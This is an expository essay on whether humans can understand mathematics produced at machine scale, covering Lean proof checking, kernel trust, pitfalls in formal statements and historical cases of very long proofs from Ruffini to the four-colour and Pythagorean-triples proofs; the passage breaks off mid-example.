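# Can humans understand mathematics produced at machine scale?

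## What does a computer check prove, and what does it mean to understand a proof?

A mathematical proof is an argument that leads from agreed starting points to a conclusion without gaps. For most of the history of mathematics, people wrote proofs for other people, and accepted a proof once competent readers had gone through it and found nothing wrong. AI systems now write proofs, other programs check them, and the results can run to millions of lines. "Machine scale" here means more mathematics, or longer proofs, than people could read in the time available.

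A computer check gives very strong grounds for believing that a theorem is true. A person who understands the proof can also explain why the theorem holds and use the proof's ideas elsewhere. Whether people can still gain that ability when mathematics is produced at machine scale is an open question.

### A proof that a program can check

Mathematics starts from axioms, statements assumed without proof. A definition names something built from earlier notions. A lemma is a result proved once and reused in other proofs. About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert made the idea of proof precise. In the version recounted in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026), a proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, "A" and "A implies B". A formal proof is written in this spirit, with enough detail that a program can check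 every step against fixed rules. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever tried to publish in Hilbert's format. Ordinary proofs skip whatever a trained reader can fill in.

Programs that check formal proofs are called proof assistants. Lean, the most popular with mathematicians, was introduced by Leonardo de Moura at Microsoft in 2013. Its main shared library, Mathlib, now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Anyone writing in Lean can cite these as they would a textbook. Formalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into formal proofs, used to be slow. Hales's theorem on the densest packing of spheres took about 20 work-years to formalize. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million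 lines.

A small case shows what such code looks like. Diophantus noticed that 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is again a sum of two squares, 4² + 7². Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, uses the general fact as an example, and in Lean it could look like this:

```
import Mathlib

def IsSumOfTwoSquares (n : ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∃ a b : ℤ, n = a^2 + b^2

theorem product_of_sums (x y : ℤ)
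    (hx : IsSumOfTwoSquares x) (hy : IsSumOfTwoSquares y) :
    IsSumOfTwoSquares (x * y) := by
  obtain ⟨a, b, hab⟩ := hx
  obtain ⟨c, d, hcd⟩ := hy
  exact ⟨a*c - b*d, a*d + b*c, by rw [hab, hcd]; ring⟩
```

The first line makes Mathlib available. The next two define what it means for an integer n to be a sum of two squares: there exist (∃) integers a and b with n = a² + b² (ℤ is the set of integers). The theorem has a name, two integers x and y, and two assumptions, `hx` and `hy`, that each of them is a sum of two squares. The claim after the colon is that x times y is also a sum of two squares. The theorem's statement ends at `:= by`, and the proof follows.

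The proof has three lines. The two beginning with `obtain` name the integers whose squares add up to x and to y. The last line gives ac − bd and ad + bc as two integers whose squares add up to xy. To confirm this, `rw` substitutes the sums of squares for x and y, and `ring` does the algebra, using lemmas such as a(b + c) = ab + ac. An author who is not ready to supply a proof can write `sorry` in its place. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) explains that `sorry` closes any goal, so a file that contains it is not yet a complete proof.

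### What remains to trust

`ring` is a tactic, a program that writes pieces of proof. Nobody needs to trust it, because every tactic has to produce a complete proof in Lean's basic language, which a much smaller program, the kernel, then checks. In Lean's logic a statement is a type, roughly as "integer" is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of the object and compares it with the statement. A faulty tactic may fail to produce a valid proof, but according to Lean's manual it does not threaten the soundness of the system. The kernel checks proofs written by an AI in the same way, so the result does not depend on the AI's reasoning, which may be erratic or opaque.

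The kernel is also software, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. It was wrong, but Lean accepted it because the kernel omitted a check. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that a fix went out one hour after the bug report. The false proof had also got past a slightly outdated version of an independent checker, through an unrelated bug. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on the blog Machine Logic, concludes that independent checking has achieved little, since its author knows of no case in which a second checker caught an error that a kernel had let through.

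Lean's developers responded with a kernel called con-leche that comes with its own formal proof of consistency. This still requires some trust. De Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the official kernel checks the consistency proof, that the proof assumes set theory is consistent, and that the compiler that builds con-leche could have bugs. A translation of con-leche into a second programming language guards against compiler bugs. A false theorem would now get through only if several quite different programs failed on the same proof, which seems unlikely.

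Lean has three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` lets one pick an element from anything that is not empty. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once they are grouped together, as when 1/2 and 2/4 are treated as the same fraction. Authors can add their own axioms, and a single false one makes every statement provable. According to Lean's manual, Lean cannot test new axioms for consistency. It can, however, list the axioms behind a theorem, which also reveals any hidden `sorry`.

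Trusting Lean's logic requires assuming slightly more than ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Earlier work had shown that Lean is free of contradiction exactly if ZFC remains so after one adds infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) strengthened this result in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* by showing that Lean and this extended ZFC prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic, a language about whole numbers and sets of them.

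### Why a person has to read the statement

No checker can confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. According to Lean's manual, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they meant to prove. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural-looking Lean version lets a, b and c range over ℕ, which in Lean includes 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean compiles the statement without an error.

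This kind of slip at least gets noticed, because nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. The Riemann hypothesis illustrates both kinds of slip. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for any complex number s with real part above 1. Riemann extended the function to every s except 1. Its zeros, the values of s where it equals 0, govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on are the "trivial zeros", and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½.

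On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the hypothesis, produced with the AI model Claude and 17 million lines long. The part that a person must read to know what it proves is tiny. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines of statement, or twenty-four with the list of axioms. Most concern a family of related functions. The lines about zeta, with a gloss after each pair of dashes, are these:

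```
def RiemannZetaZerosOnLine : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ,                                -- for every complex number s,
    riemannZeta s = 0 →                   -- if zeta is zero at s,
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * ((n : ℂ) + 1)) →  -- and s is not -2, -4, -6, ...
    s ≠ 1 →                               -- and s is not 1,
    s.re = 1 / 2                          -- then s has real part 1/2
```

Without the clause about −2, −4, −6, the statement would be false, with s = −2 as a counterexample, and no proof of it could compile. Changing `s ≠ 1` to `1 ≤ s.re` instead would restrict the statement to zeros whose real part is at least 1. Mathlib already contains a proof that there are no such zeros, so the altered statement would be vacuously true, and a line or two would prove it. Every kernel would accept that proof. The definition could keep its name, but the proof would establish only what mathematicians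 already knew in the nineteenth century.

Experts also make mistakes in formal statements, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Loeffler's first version of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib lacked the clause `s ≠ 1`. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Because Lean sets 1/0 to 0, the definition produced a "junk" value at 1 that nobody had chosen. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if this value were 0, the statement would be false for a reason unrelated to primes. The value turned out to be (γ − log 4π)/2, about −0.977 (γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577), so the missing clause did no harm.

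The terms in a statement need checking too, because `riemannZeta` is only a name for a construction in Mathlib. One way to gain confidence in a definition is to prove familiar facts about it, and Loeffler and Stoll proved several for this one, including Euler's formula ζ(2) = π²/6. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of Alpöge's files, found that the files use Mathlib's definitions unaltered and depend only on the three standard axioms. The Lean and Mathlib communities vouched for both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

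Other statements are much harder to read. The Xena Project's post discusses an AI-generated formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. The post also reports that of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did, but a hurried reader could easily have assumed so.

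### Knowing, following and seeing why

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker accepted the whole proof in three minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. That run gave people excellent grounds for believing the theorem but didn't make any of them better able to explain it.

The two-squares theorem shows the same gap on a scale where one can see all of it. Someone who watches Lean accept the file knows that the theorem is true. Someone who multiplies out the brackets by hand can go further and follow every step of the proof:

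(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Yet, as Avigad observes, this proof leaves the result mysterious. Why ac − bd? Who would think of it?

Avigad's second proof answers that. It uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i² = −1. The number −i also has square −1, and addition and multiplication cannot tell i and −i apart. So if one swaps i for −i throughout a correct calculation, it stays correct. The swap turns α = a + bi into its conjugate, ᾱ = a − bi, and the conjugate of a product is therefore the product of the conjugates. Define the norm N(α) as α times ᾱ, which works out to a² + b². A sum of two squares is then the same thing as a norm, and norms multiply:

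N(αβ) = αβ · ᾱβ̄ = αᾱ · ββ̄ = N(α)N(β)

The equation (a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i also explains where the strange expressions come from. A reader who understands this sees why the theorem holds.

Understanding why a proof works takes more than following its steps carefully. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who wrote in 1908 that most people want to know why the steps of a proof "are linked together in one order rather than in another", and feel they have not understood until they do. Mathematicians can also have an insight before it has been checked. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) quotes the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn, who complained that William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces was "a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints".

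Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, wrote the best-known defence of understanding as the aim of mathematics, partly in reply to that complaint. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding. He preferred this to asking how they prove theorems, which assumes that progress consists of proving them. He measured success by whether mathematicians' work helps people think more clearly and effectively about mathematics. One of his examples is a beginner who has a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then finds that they did not want a list of answers.

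Jaffe and Quinn were not convinced, and their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* argued that understanding comes on many levels and that someone as exceptionally able as Thurston should be wary of generalizing from what informal channels had done for him. Hanna and Larvor's *As Thurston Says* criticizes the habit of drawing general conclusions from famous mathematicians' remarks, and reviews evidence that mathematicians' opinions about their practice are diverse and unstable. So it is safer to take Thurston as describing an aim that many mathematicians hold than one they all share. The original quarrel was largely about how much rigour to give up for the sake of understanding. Proof assistants make that trade-off less pressing because rigour is becoming easier to achieve, and what people understand is then a separate question.

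### How an observer could tell

Thurston also called understanding "an individual and internal matter", hard to be fully aware of and often hard to communicate. An observer therefore has little evidence of it. Avigad proposes to treat understanding as a set of abilities. A teacher asked what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will describe the problems the student can solve, the kinds of reasoning they can carry out, and the theorems they can state and apply. Likewise, understanding a proof means being able to justify its steps and to find it, and others like it, for oneself. Avigad sets aside how a brain or a program implements these abilities, so the account can cover students, software and whole research communities.

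Defining understanding by abilities leaves some vagueness. Which abilities count depends on the context, and a person can have more or fewer of them, so "does she understand it?" rarely has a plain yes or no answer. Avigad accepts this on the grounds that ordinary talk about concepts is vague in the same way. Other philosophers prefer different accounts, such as Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris, who tie understanding a proof to seeing it as the execution of a rational plan. According to an essay in *Boston Review*, no two philosophers now working on the subject conceive of understanding in the same way. The abilities account has a clear practical advantage because one can test for abilities.

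To find out whether someone understands the two-squares theorem, an observer could start by asking them to explain the proof to a newcomer and answer questions, including why a particular step is there. The observer might then ask for the main idea in one sentence. A good answer is "Sums of two squares are norms, and norms multiply." Someone who has only expanded the brackets can say little more than that the terms cancel.

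Changing the problem reveals more than asking for an explanation, because a person can memorize an explanation. For example, an observer could ask about numbers of the form a² + 2b². Anyone who understands the idea will replace i with √−2 and find that the same argument works. In one case, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2·4². The observer should ask the person to find the new formula, not merely to confirm it, because `ring` can confirm it instantly once someone has typed it in.

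The argument breaks down for sums of three squares. Both 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0² are sums of three squares, but their product, 15, is not. The norm proof would need a number system whose norm is a sum of three squares, and none exists. Someone who understands the proof therefore has reason to expect trouble before trying any numbers, while someone who knows only the two-squares identity does not.

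These tests examine one person, but mathematics is mostly collective. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes Thurston's view that mathematics exists only in a living community that spreads understanding. Thurston observed that people within a subfield share techniques and learn to copy each other's ways of thinking, so ideas spread quickly among them but often don't reach other subfields at all. Vukutu's *Thurston on mathematical proof* (2013) reproduces a passage in which he says that mathematicians give up on even the basic concepts of neighbouring subfields unless they encountered them as graduate students.

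A community can therefore understand a long proof that no single member understands, as long as each part has someone who can explain and adapt it, and enough people know how the parts fit together. One person can also understand a proof before managing to explain it to others. We can test whether a community understands a proof by looking for people other than the discoverer who can teach it, answer objections to it and use its methods on new problems. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines a computer producing a valid but impenetrable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, a few years before Andrew Wiles proved it. Mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover the ideas that made Wiles's proof important.

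## How have mathematicians accepted results they could not fully read?

Mathematicians have often had to decide whether to accept a proof that few or none of them could read to the end, and they faced this problem well before they had computers. For each case, it helps to know how long the proof was, who could read it, why mathematicians accepted it, and whether they later came to understand it.

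### Ruffini's 500 pages and Abel's six

The quadratic formula solves any equation of degree two using only the coefficients, ordinary arithmetic and a square root. Italian mathematicians of the sixteenth century found similar formulas for degrees three and four, and then progress stopped. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a book of some 500 pages to show that no such formula exists for the general equation of degree five, the quintic. MacTutor's *Paolo Ruffini* quotes the introduction, in which Ruffini announced a very important theorem that he believed he could assert "if I do not err".

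Hardly anyone engaged with the book. *Paolo Ruffini* (2008), a blog post on the history of the problem, describes unanswered letters and objections from Gian Malfatti that rested on a misunderstanding. In 1810 Ruffini asked the Institute in Paris for a formal verdict, then waited more than a year. *Unknown Quantity* (Derbyshire, 2006) lists three further proofs, from 1803, 1808 and 1813, none of which satisfied Ruffini's fellow mathematicians. The blog post attributes the poor reception to the difficulty of the argument and a reluctance to believe its conclusion.

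The central idea came from Joseph-Louis Lagrange. If x² + bx + c = 0 has solutions r and s, then their sum is −b and their product is c, and neither changes when r and s trade places. The difference r − s changes sign, but its square, b² − 4c, stays the same. So the square root in the quadratic formula turns a symmetric quantity into one that differs depending on which solution is r and which is s. Five solutions can trade places in 120 ways, and a formula for the quintic would have to break all that symmetry by taking one root after another. Ruffini saw that the process can go no further after a single square root.

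His proof also had a gap. In the quadratic case, the square root is itself a simple expression in the solutions, namely r − s. Ruffini assumed without proof that the same holds for every root that a quintic formula might use. Niels Henrik Abel proved this in 1824, in a six-page pamphlet. *A short elementary proof of the insolvability of the equation* (2015) still keeps Ruffini's and Abel's steps separate, first proving a weaker "Ruffini Theorem" and then extending it to the full result with a "Rationalization Lemma".

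The contrast between 500 pages and six is a little misleading, because Abel was paying the printer himself and shortened the argument to save money. A fuller version followed two years later. He also had more earlier work to cite, including a theorem that Augustin-Louis Cauchy proved in 1815, which Rice (2024) describes in *Abel Answers*. It implies that if an expression in five quantities takes fewer than five values when the quantities are rearranged, it takes at most two. Cauchy was one of the few people who had studied Ruffini's book, so some of Ruffini's ideas reached Abel through him. Mathematicians did come to understand the result fully. Évariste Galois soon found a test for which equations have such formulas, and undergraduates now learn it.

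### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours were enough to colour a map of the English counties so that no two neighbours matched, and he asked whether this was true of every map. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short, elegant proof that it was. The proof was wrong even though mathematicians could read all of it, and it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

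Kempe's method still underlies every known proof. Represent each country by a point, and join two points if their countries share a border. Suppose that some maps need a fifth colour, and take the smallest of them. Leonhard Euler had shown that some point must have at most five neighbours. Without that point, the map is smaller, so four colours are enough. If the removed point's neighbours use only three of them, the point can go back in with the fourth.

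The first hard case is an uncoloured point whose four neighbours are red, green, blue and yellow, in that order around it. If no path of alternating red and blue points connects the red neighbour to the blue one, one can swap the two colours along every such path that starts at the red neighbour. The red neighbour turns blue, which frees red for the uncoloured point. If a path does connect them, it forms a loop with the uncoloured point, and the loop separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. No path of green and yellow points can cross the loop, so one can swap green and yellow on one side of it, which frees one of those colours. With five neighbours, Kempe needed two swaps, and Heawood showed that they can interfere with each other.

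Mathematicians repaired the argument by replacing "a point with at most five neighbours" with a longer list of patterns, called configurations. The list must be unavoidable, meaning that every map contains at least one entry, and each entry must be reducible, meaning that no smallest counterexample can contain it. Heinrich Heesch developed a method for finding unavoidable lists. It adds lines until every region is a triangle, which only makes colouring harder, and gives each point with d neighbours a charge of 6 − d. By Euler's formula, the total charge is exactly 12. The method then moves charge between nearby points by fixed rules. Since the total stays at 12, some point must end up with positive charge. The last step is to work out which surroundings could leave a point with positive charge.

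Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed this in 1976 with 1,482 configurations, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026). A computer checked that each was reducible. *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) reports that Haken often played down their share of the credit, saying, "We did the last 20 percent."

The unread part of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem included more than the computer's work. Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* quotes their description of what a reader had to face: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, 400 pages of microfiche, and about 1,200 hours of computer time. They added that "few mathematicians have read them in any detail". The most thorough check that Thomas knew of was a master's thesis, whose author checked about 40 percent of one part in a year. As far as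 Thomas knew, nobody had independently verified the whole of the part that could supposedly be checked by hand.

Thomas and three colleagues, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders and Paul Seymour, tried to verify Appel and Haken's proof, soon gave up, and wrote their own. They kept the original plan but cut the list to 633 configurations and the number of rules for moving charge from 487 to 32. Other people then verified the whole proof, including the computer part. Mathematicians immediately accepted this version, published in 1997. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq. In *Formal Proof*, he remarks that even the triumph of 1976 had "a hint of defeat", because a computer had done the proof.

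In March 2026 a team that included Mikkel Thorup and Carsten Thomassen posted another computer proof of the four colour theorem. It has 8,202 configurations, more than any earlier proof, but graph theorists learned more from it. Earlier proofs searched for configurations near points with positive charge. The new one also searches "flat" regions, where every point has six neighbours and zero charge. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) shows that the number of separate places where a map can be simplified grows at least in proportion to the number of countries, n. Earlier proofs guaranteed only one such place. An algorithm can therefore simplify many places at once and colour the map in roughly n log n steps, where the previous method took n². For a million countries, that means something like 20 million steps instead of a trillion. The team is now applying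 the techniques to maps on other surfaces, such as a doughnut.

People have learned a good deal from the proofs of the four colour theorem, but no one has a short explanation of why four colours are enough. Thomassen told Quanta Magazine that he would like a proof without a computer and will never stop thinking about it.

### Did the computer make mathematics empirical?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour theorem was not a theorem in the traditional sense. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, quote his reason, which was that "no mathematician has seen a proof of the 4CT", and probably none ever would. He held that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a person can understand, review and verify it as a whole. Appel and Haken's printed argument has a gap where the case checks belong, filled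 by a report that a machine ran and gave a certain output. Such a report is the kind of evidence a laboratory provides. If mathematicians accept the theorem on that basis, they know it partly by experiment, and mathematics has become partly an empirical science.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that this was nothing new. Anyone who relies on a long hand calculation also makes an empirical assumption, that whoever did it made no slips, and people slip more often than computers do. Kempe's proof, for example, was fully surveyable but wrong. Tanswell and Berg quote the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "you can choose your level of paranoia". A reader who worries about a computer's mistakes can run the program on another machine, or formalize the proof as Gonthier did.

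Tanswell and Berg also doubt that the case checks were ever beyond human patience, since the mobile game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels. That comparison understates the work, because checking a large configuration may require considering every way of colouring the ring of countries around it. A ring of 14 has 199,291 colourings, even when colourings that differ only by swapping colours are counted as one.

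The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposes that a proof must be transferable, meaning that a relevant expert should become convinced just by considering each of the steps. It is unclear whether the four-colour proof meets this standard. Written out in full, it contains everything needed to convince a reader, but no expert is going to consider each step. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace the contrast between proofs and experiments to Ludwig Wittgenstein, and argue that some of the alleged problems disappear in light of his work.

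The replies to Tymoczko are convincing about whether to believe the theorem. Since 2005, doubting it has meant doubting a small checking program that many people have examined. But the replies don't address understanding, which surveyability also provides. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, thinks the controversy revealed that a proof can certify a conclusion without explaining it. Thurston had read the episode the same way in his 1994 essay. He thought the controversy had little to do with doubt about the theorem and came from a continuing desire for a proof that people could understand.

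### A proof spread across a community

Tymoczko's standard would also exclude many proofs written entirely by people, the largest being the classification of finite simple groups.

A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries, such as the eight ways of turning or flipping a square so that it looks the same. Simple groups do not break down into smaller pieces, much as prime numbers do not factor. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The proof is spread over hundreds of journal articles and is probably 10,000 to 20,000 pages long. Solomon recalls in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* that Daniel Gorenstein, one of the project's leaders, called it "The Thirty Years' War".

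No one person had read it all. Each part had experts, and a few people knew how the parts fitted together, so this is a real case of the collective understanding described earlier. However, in an article that MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* reproduces in part, Michael Aschbacher wrote that the proof is "not an ordinary proof because of its length and complexity", and that it was already somewhat controversial in the 1980s.

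Even the people who worked on it expected it to contain many errors. According to Tanswell and Berg, this did not trouble them much because they believed the errors were "fixable", meaning that experts could easily correct each one without substantial new mathematics. They also reasoned that someone would have noticed any serious error by now.

According to *A Dumb Group Theory Question* (2018), mathematicians announced the classification in 1983 and later found that the analysis of the "quasithin" groups, which are small in a certain technical sense, was incomplete. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004, with more than 1,200 pages. By the definition above, the gap was not a fixable error. The experts were still right about the theorem, but they were lucky that the missing case contained no new groups. *The Classification*, a page on Mark Ronan's website, quotes the worry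 that someone without a strong conviction that a certain group existed might have "disproved" a real one along the way.

In the 1980s, Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a second-generation proof, which gathers the argument into a single series of books that should come to around 7,000 pages. Other group theorists have been working on a third approach with different tools. These projects shorten the proof and help pass it on, since much of what the original experts knew about its structure was never in the articles. An AI-generated formalization like the one discussed earlier could make the theorem more certain if its definitions are right, but it would not train anyone to replace the retiring experts.

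Most mathematicians who use the classification of finite simple groups have never tried to understand its proof. They can use the theorem without being able to explain why it is true, because they only need to take its list of groups and check that some property holds for each family and each exception.

### Two proofs that defeated the referees

In 1611 Johannes Kepler guessed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more space than the way greengrocers pile oranges, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74 percent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, made up of a few hundred pages of text and several gigabytes of computer calculations. Hales devised the plan himself, building on a suggestion from the 1950s that the problem could be reduced to a finite calculation. Any better packing would have to contain one of about 5,000 local arrangements, and a computer ruled them out by solving around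 100,000 small optimization problems.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the paper to a panel of twelve referees. After four years, they reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The journal published the written part in 2005. By then Hales had started Flyspeck, the 20-work-year project mentioned in the previous section. It ended in 2014 with a complete formal proof, which removed the referees' remaining doubt. Hales also had to rewrite the argument as a book-length blueprint for the formalizers, and this helped human readers more than the formal proof did. Neither the blueprint nor the formal proof gave a short explanation of why the greengrocers' stacking is the densest.

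In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a much longer proof. The problem was whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5 (where 3² + 4² = 5²), is all one colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible once 7,825 is included. The proof of impossibility took up 200 terabytes, which would fill over 60 billion pages at 3,000 characters a page.

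A smaller problem of the same type shows what such a proof is like. The task is to colour the numbers 1 to 5 using two colours so that a, b and c are never all the same colour when a + b = c, where a and b may be equal.

- Say that 1 is red. Then 2 is blue, because 1 + 1 = 2.
- Then 4 is red, because 2 + 2 = 4.
- Then 5 is blue, because 1 + 4 = 5.
- Now 3 cannot be red, because 1 + 3 = 4, and it cannot be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

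Every step of the two-colour proof is trivial, and a person can hold the whole proof in their head. With five colours, the largest number one can reach is 160, and the proof Heule announced in 2017 is two petabytes long.

Nobody has read the whole Pythagorean triples proof or ever will. Mathematicians had little trouble accepting it because the human part is short. It consists of translating the problem into logic, using symmetry to avoid repeated work, and dividing what remains into about a million cases. A program searched the cases, and a separate, simpler program checked the result. Anyone can understand why such a search settles the question, but no one learns from it why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number. There may be no reason beyond the calculation itself.

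### When the standard of insight changes

In all these cases, people agreed about what a good explanation would look like but disagreed about whether they had one. In other cases, people change their standard for what counts as a good explanation.

Isaac Newton was one of the best algebraists of his time, but he thought algebra was a poor way to present geometry. The dispute centred on an ancient problem that Newton knew from Pappus. The problem is to find all points for which the product of the distances to two given lines is in a fixed ratio to the product of the distances to two other given lines. René Descartes solved it by giving each point coordinates x and y. The distance to a line is then a simple expression like 3x + 4y − 2 (up to a constant factor), so the condition on the products becomes an equation of degree two. Curves with such equations are conic sections (ellipses, parabolas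 and hyperbolas).

Guicciardini (2016), in *A brief introduction to the mathematical work of Isaac Newton*, quotes Newton's judgement from the late 1670s that Descartes's calculation, if written out in words as the ancients would have done, would be "so tedious and entangled as to provoke nausea", and that readers might not understand it. Newton found a purely geometrical solution, which he later printed in the *Principia*. In 1694 he told David Gregory that algebra was suited to discovery but "entirely unfit to consign to writing and commit to posterity".

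Newton preferred geometry to algebra partly because he held that one understands a curve by knowing how to draw it. He considered a circle simpler than an ellipse because a compass can draw it, a difference their equations don't show, since both are of degree two. He also wanted mathematics to give certainty to natural philosophy, and his own algebraic methods relied on guesswork that critics could attack. Guicciardini warns against treating Newton as merely backward, since he was defending visual clarity, elegance and a connection to the physical world.

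Algebra won anyway, partly because it is more general. Unlike Newton's solution, Descartes's method extends to any number of lines. Within a few decades Pierre Varignon, Johann Bernoulli and Leonhard Euler were rewriting the mechanics of the *Principia* as equations. Most people with scientific training would now find Descartes's solution more illuminating than Newton's. They grew up with algebra and can see the geometry through the symbols that Newton thought hid it.

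In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh collects later shifts of this kind. He uses "cryptomorphism" for a translation between two ways of doing the same mathematics that feel entirely different to the people doing it. Algebra went through several such rewritings in the twentieth century. Around 1900 it was largely about equations and algorithms. Emmy Noether rebuilt it around abstract structures, and the Bourbaki group, Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane, and then Alexander Grothendieck influenced further rewritings. In 1944 André Weil compared the growing number of languages in mathematics to Babel. David Mumford recalled that Oscar Zariski and Jean-Pierre Serre were doing the same thing, "but they had a totally different language for it".

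These changes had drawbacks, and Venkatesh's best example is Kurt Heegner. In the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi from the previous section, every number factors into primes in essentially one way. Carl Friedrich Gauss had asked which similar number systems share this property. Heegner, a high school teacher, answered the question in 1952, but mathematicians disregarded his proof until after his death. They recognized that it was essentially right only once others had proved the same result. Heegner was an outsider, and he relied on work by Heinrich Weber that was imprecise in places. Venkatesh suggests that mathematicians may also have disregarded the proof because Weber's explicit style, full of particular functions and formulas, had gone out of fashion.

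The style was what made the proof possible. Modern textbooks use a function called j, while Weber often preferred a more cumbersome set of functions, one of which he called f. At the point √−11, the value of f solves

x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2 = 0

and the value of j solves

x³ − 1122662608x² + 270413882112x − 653249011576832 = 0.

Heegner's argument used relations among Weber's functions that someone who thinks only in terms of j would be unlikely to notice. His proof was short, written by a human, and essentially correct, but for years mathematicians didn't understand it because they were no longer familiar with those functions.

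Venkatesh expects that reasoning machines could lead to another rewriting of mathematics. Concepts save mental effort, so people need a concept less if a machine can do the routine work it saved them. He thinks mathematicians of today and of the near future might find each other almost unintelligible.

That makes it harder to say that people will never understand some piece of machine mathematics, since later generations may learn to think differently. But the precedent is limited, because people invented Descartes's algebra for their own use and taught it to students, who then used it for everything else. A machine's way of working becomes a human standard of insight only if people can learn it too.

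### What changes when nobody designed the argument

Of the five long proofs above, only the one about the quintic has become both short and well explained. The four-colour proof shrank in 1997 and grew again in 2026, and still needs a computer. The classification is getting shorter but will remain enormous. The proof of Kepler's conjecture is now more certain and more clearly explained. Heule's team compressed their 200-terabyte proof to a 68-gigabyte file from which a computer can rebuild it, but this doesn't help a human reader.

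Some other long proofs have become much shorter. Emanuel Lasker needed 98 pages in 1905 to prove a theorem about polynomials that now takes less than one. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 proof on removing singular points from curved spaces went from 216 pages to perhaps 10 or 20. In both cases later mathematicians had better concepts. A proof can also be short because it relies on work published elsewhere. Pierre Deligne's 1974 paper on the Weil conjectures has about 30 pages, but by his own estimate it depends on some 2,000 pages of background. These examples suggest that a long proof may not stay long, but they don't show that mathematicians will come to understand it just by waiting.

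The precedents are also weaker guides to the present because, in every one of them, people designed the argument. Appel and Haken could say what their computer was checking, and why success would prove the theorem, before it had finished. The unread part was a list of similar tasks, so a reader could work through one configuration and get a fair idea of the rest. Even the 60 billion pages of the Pythagorean triples proof are all instances of an idea that takes a paragraph to state.

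A much smaller result that Venkatesh discusses lacks this feature. In 1993 William McCune used OTTER, a theorem-proving program from Argonne National Laboratory, to show that a single equation can define a group:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

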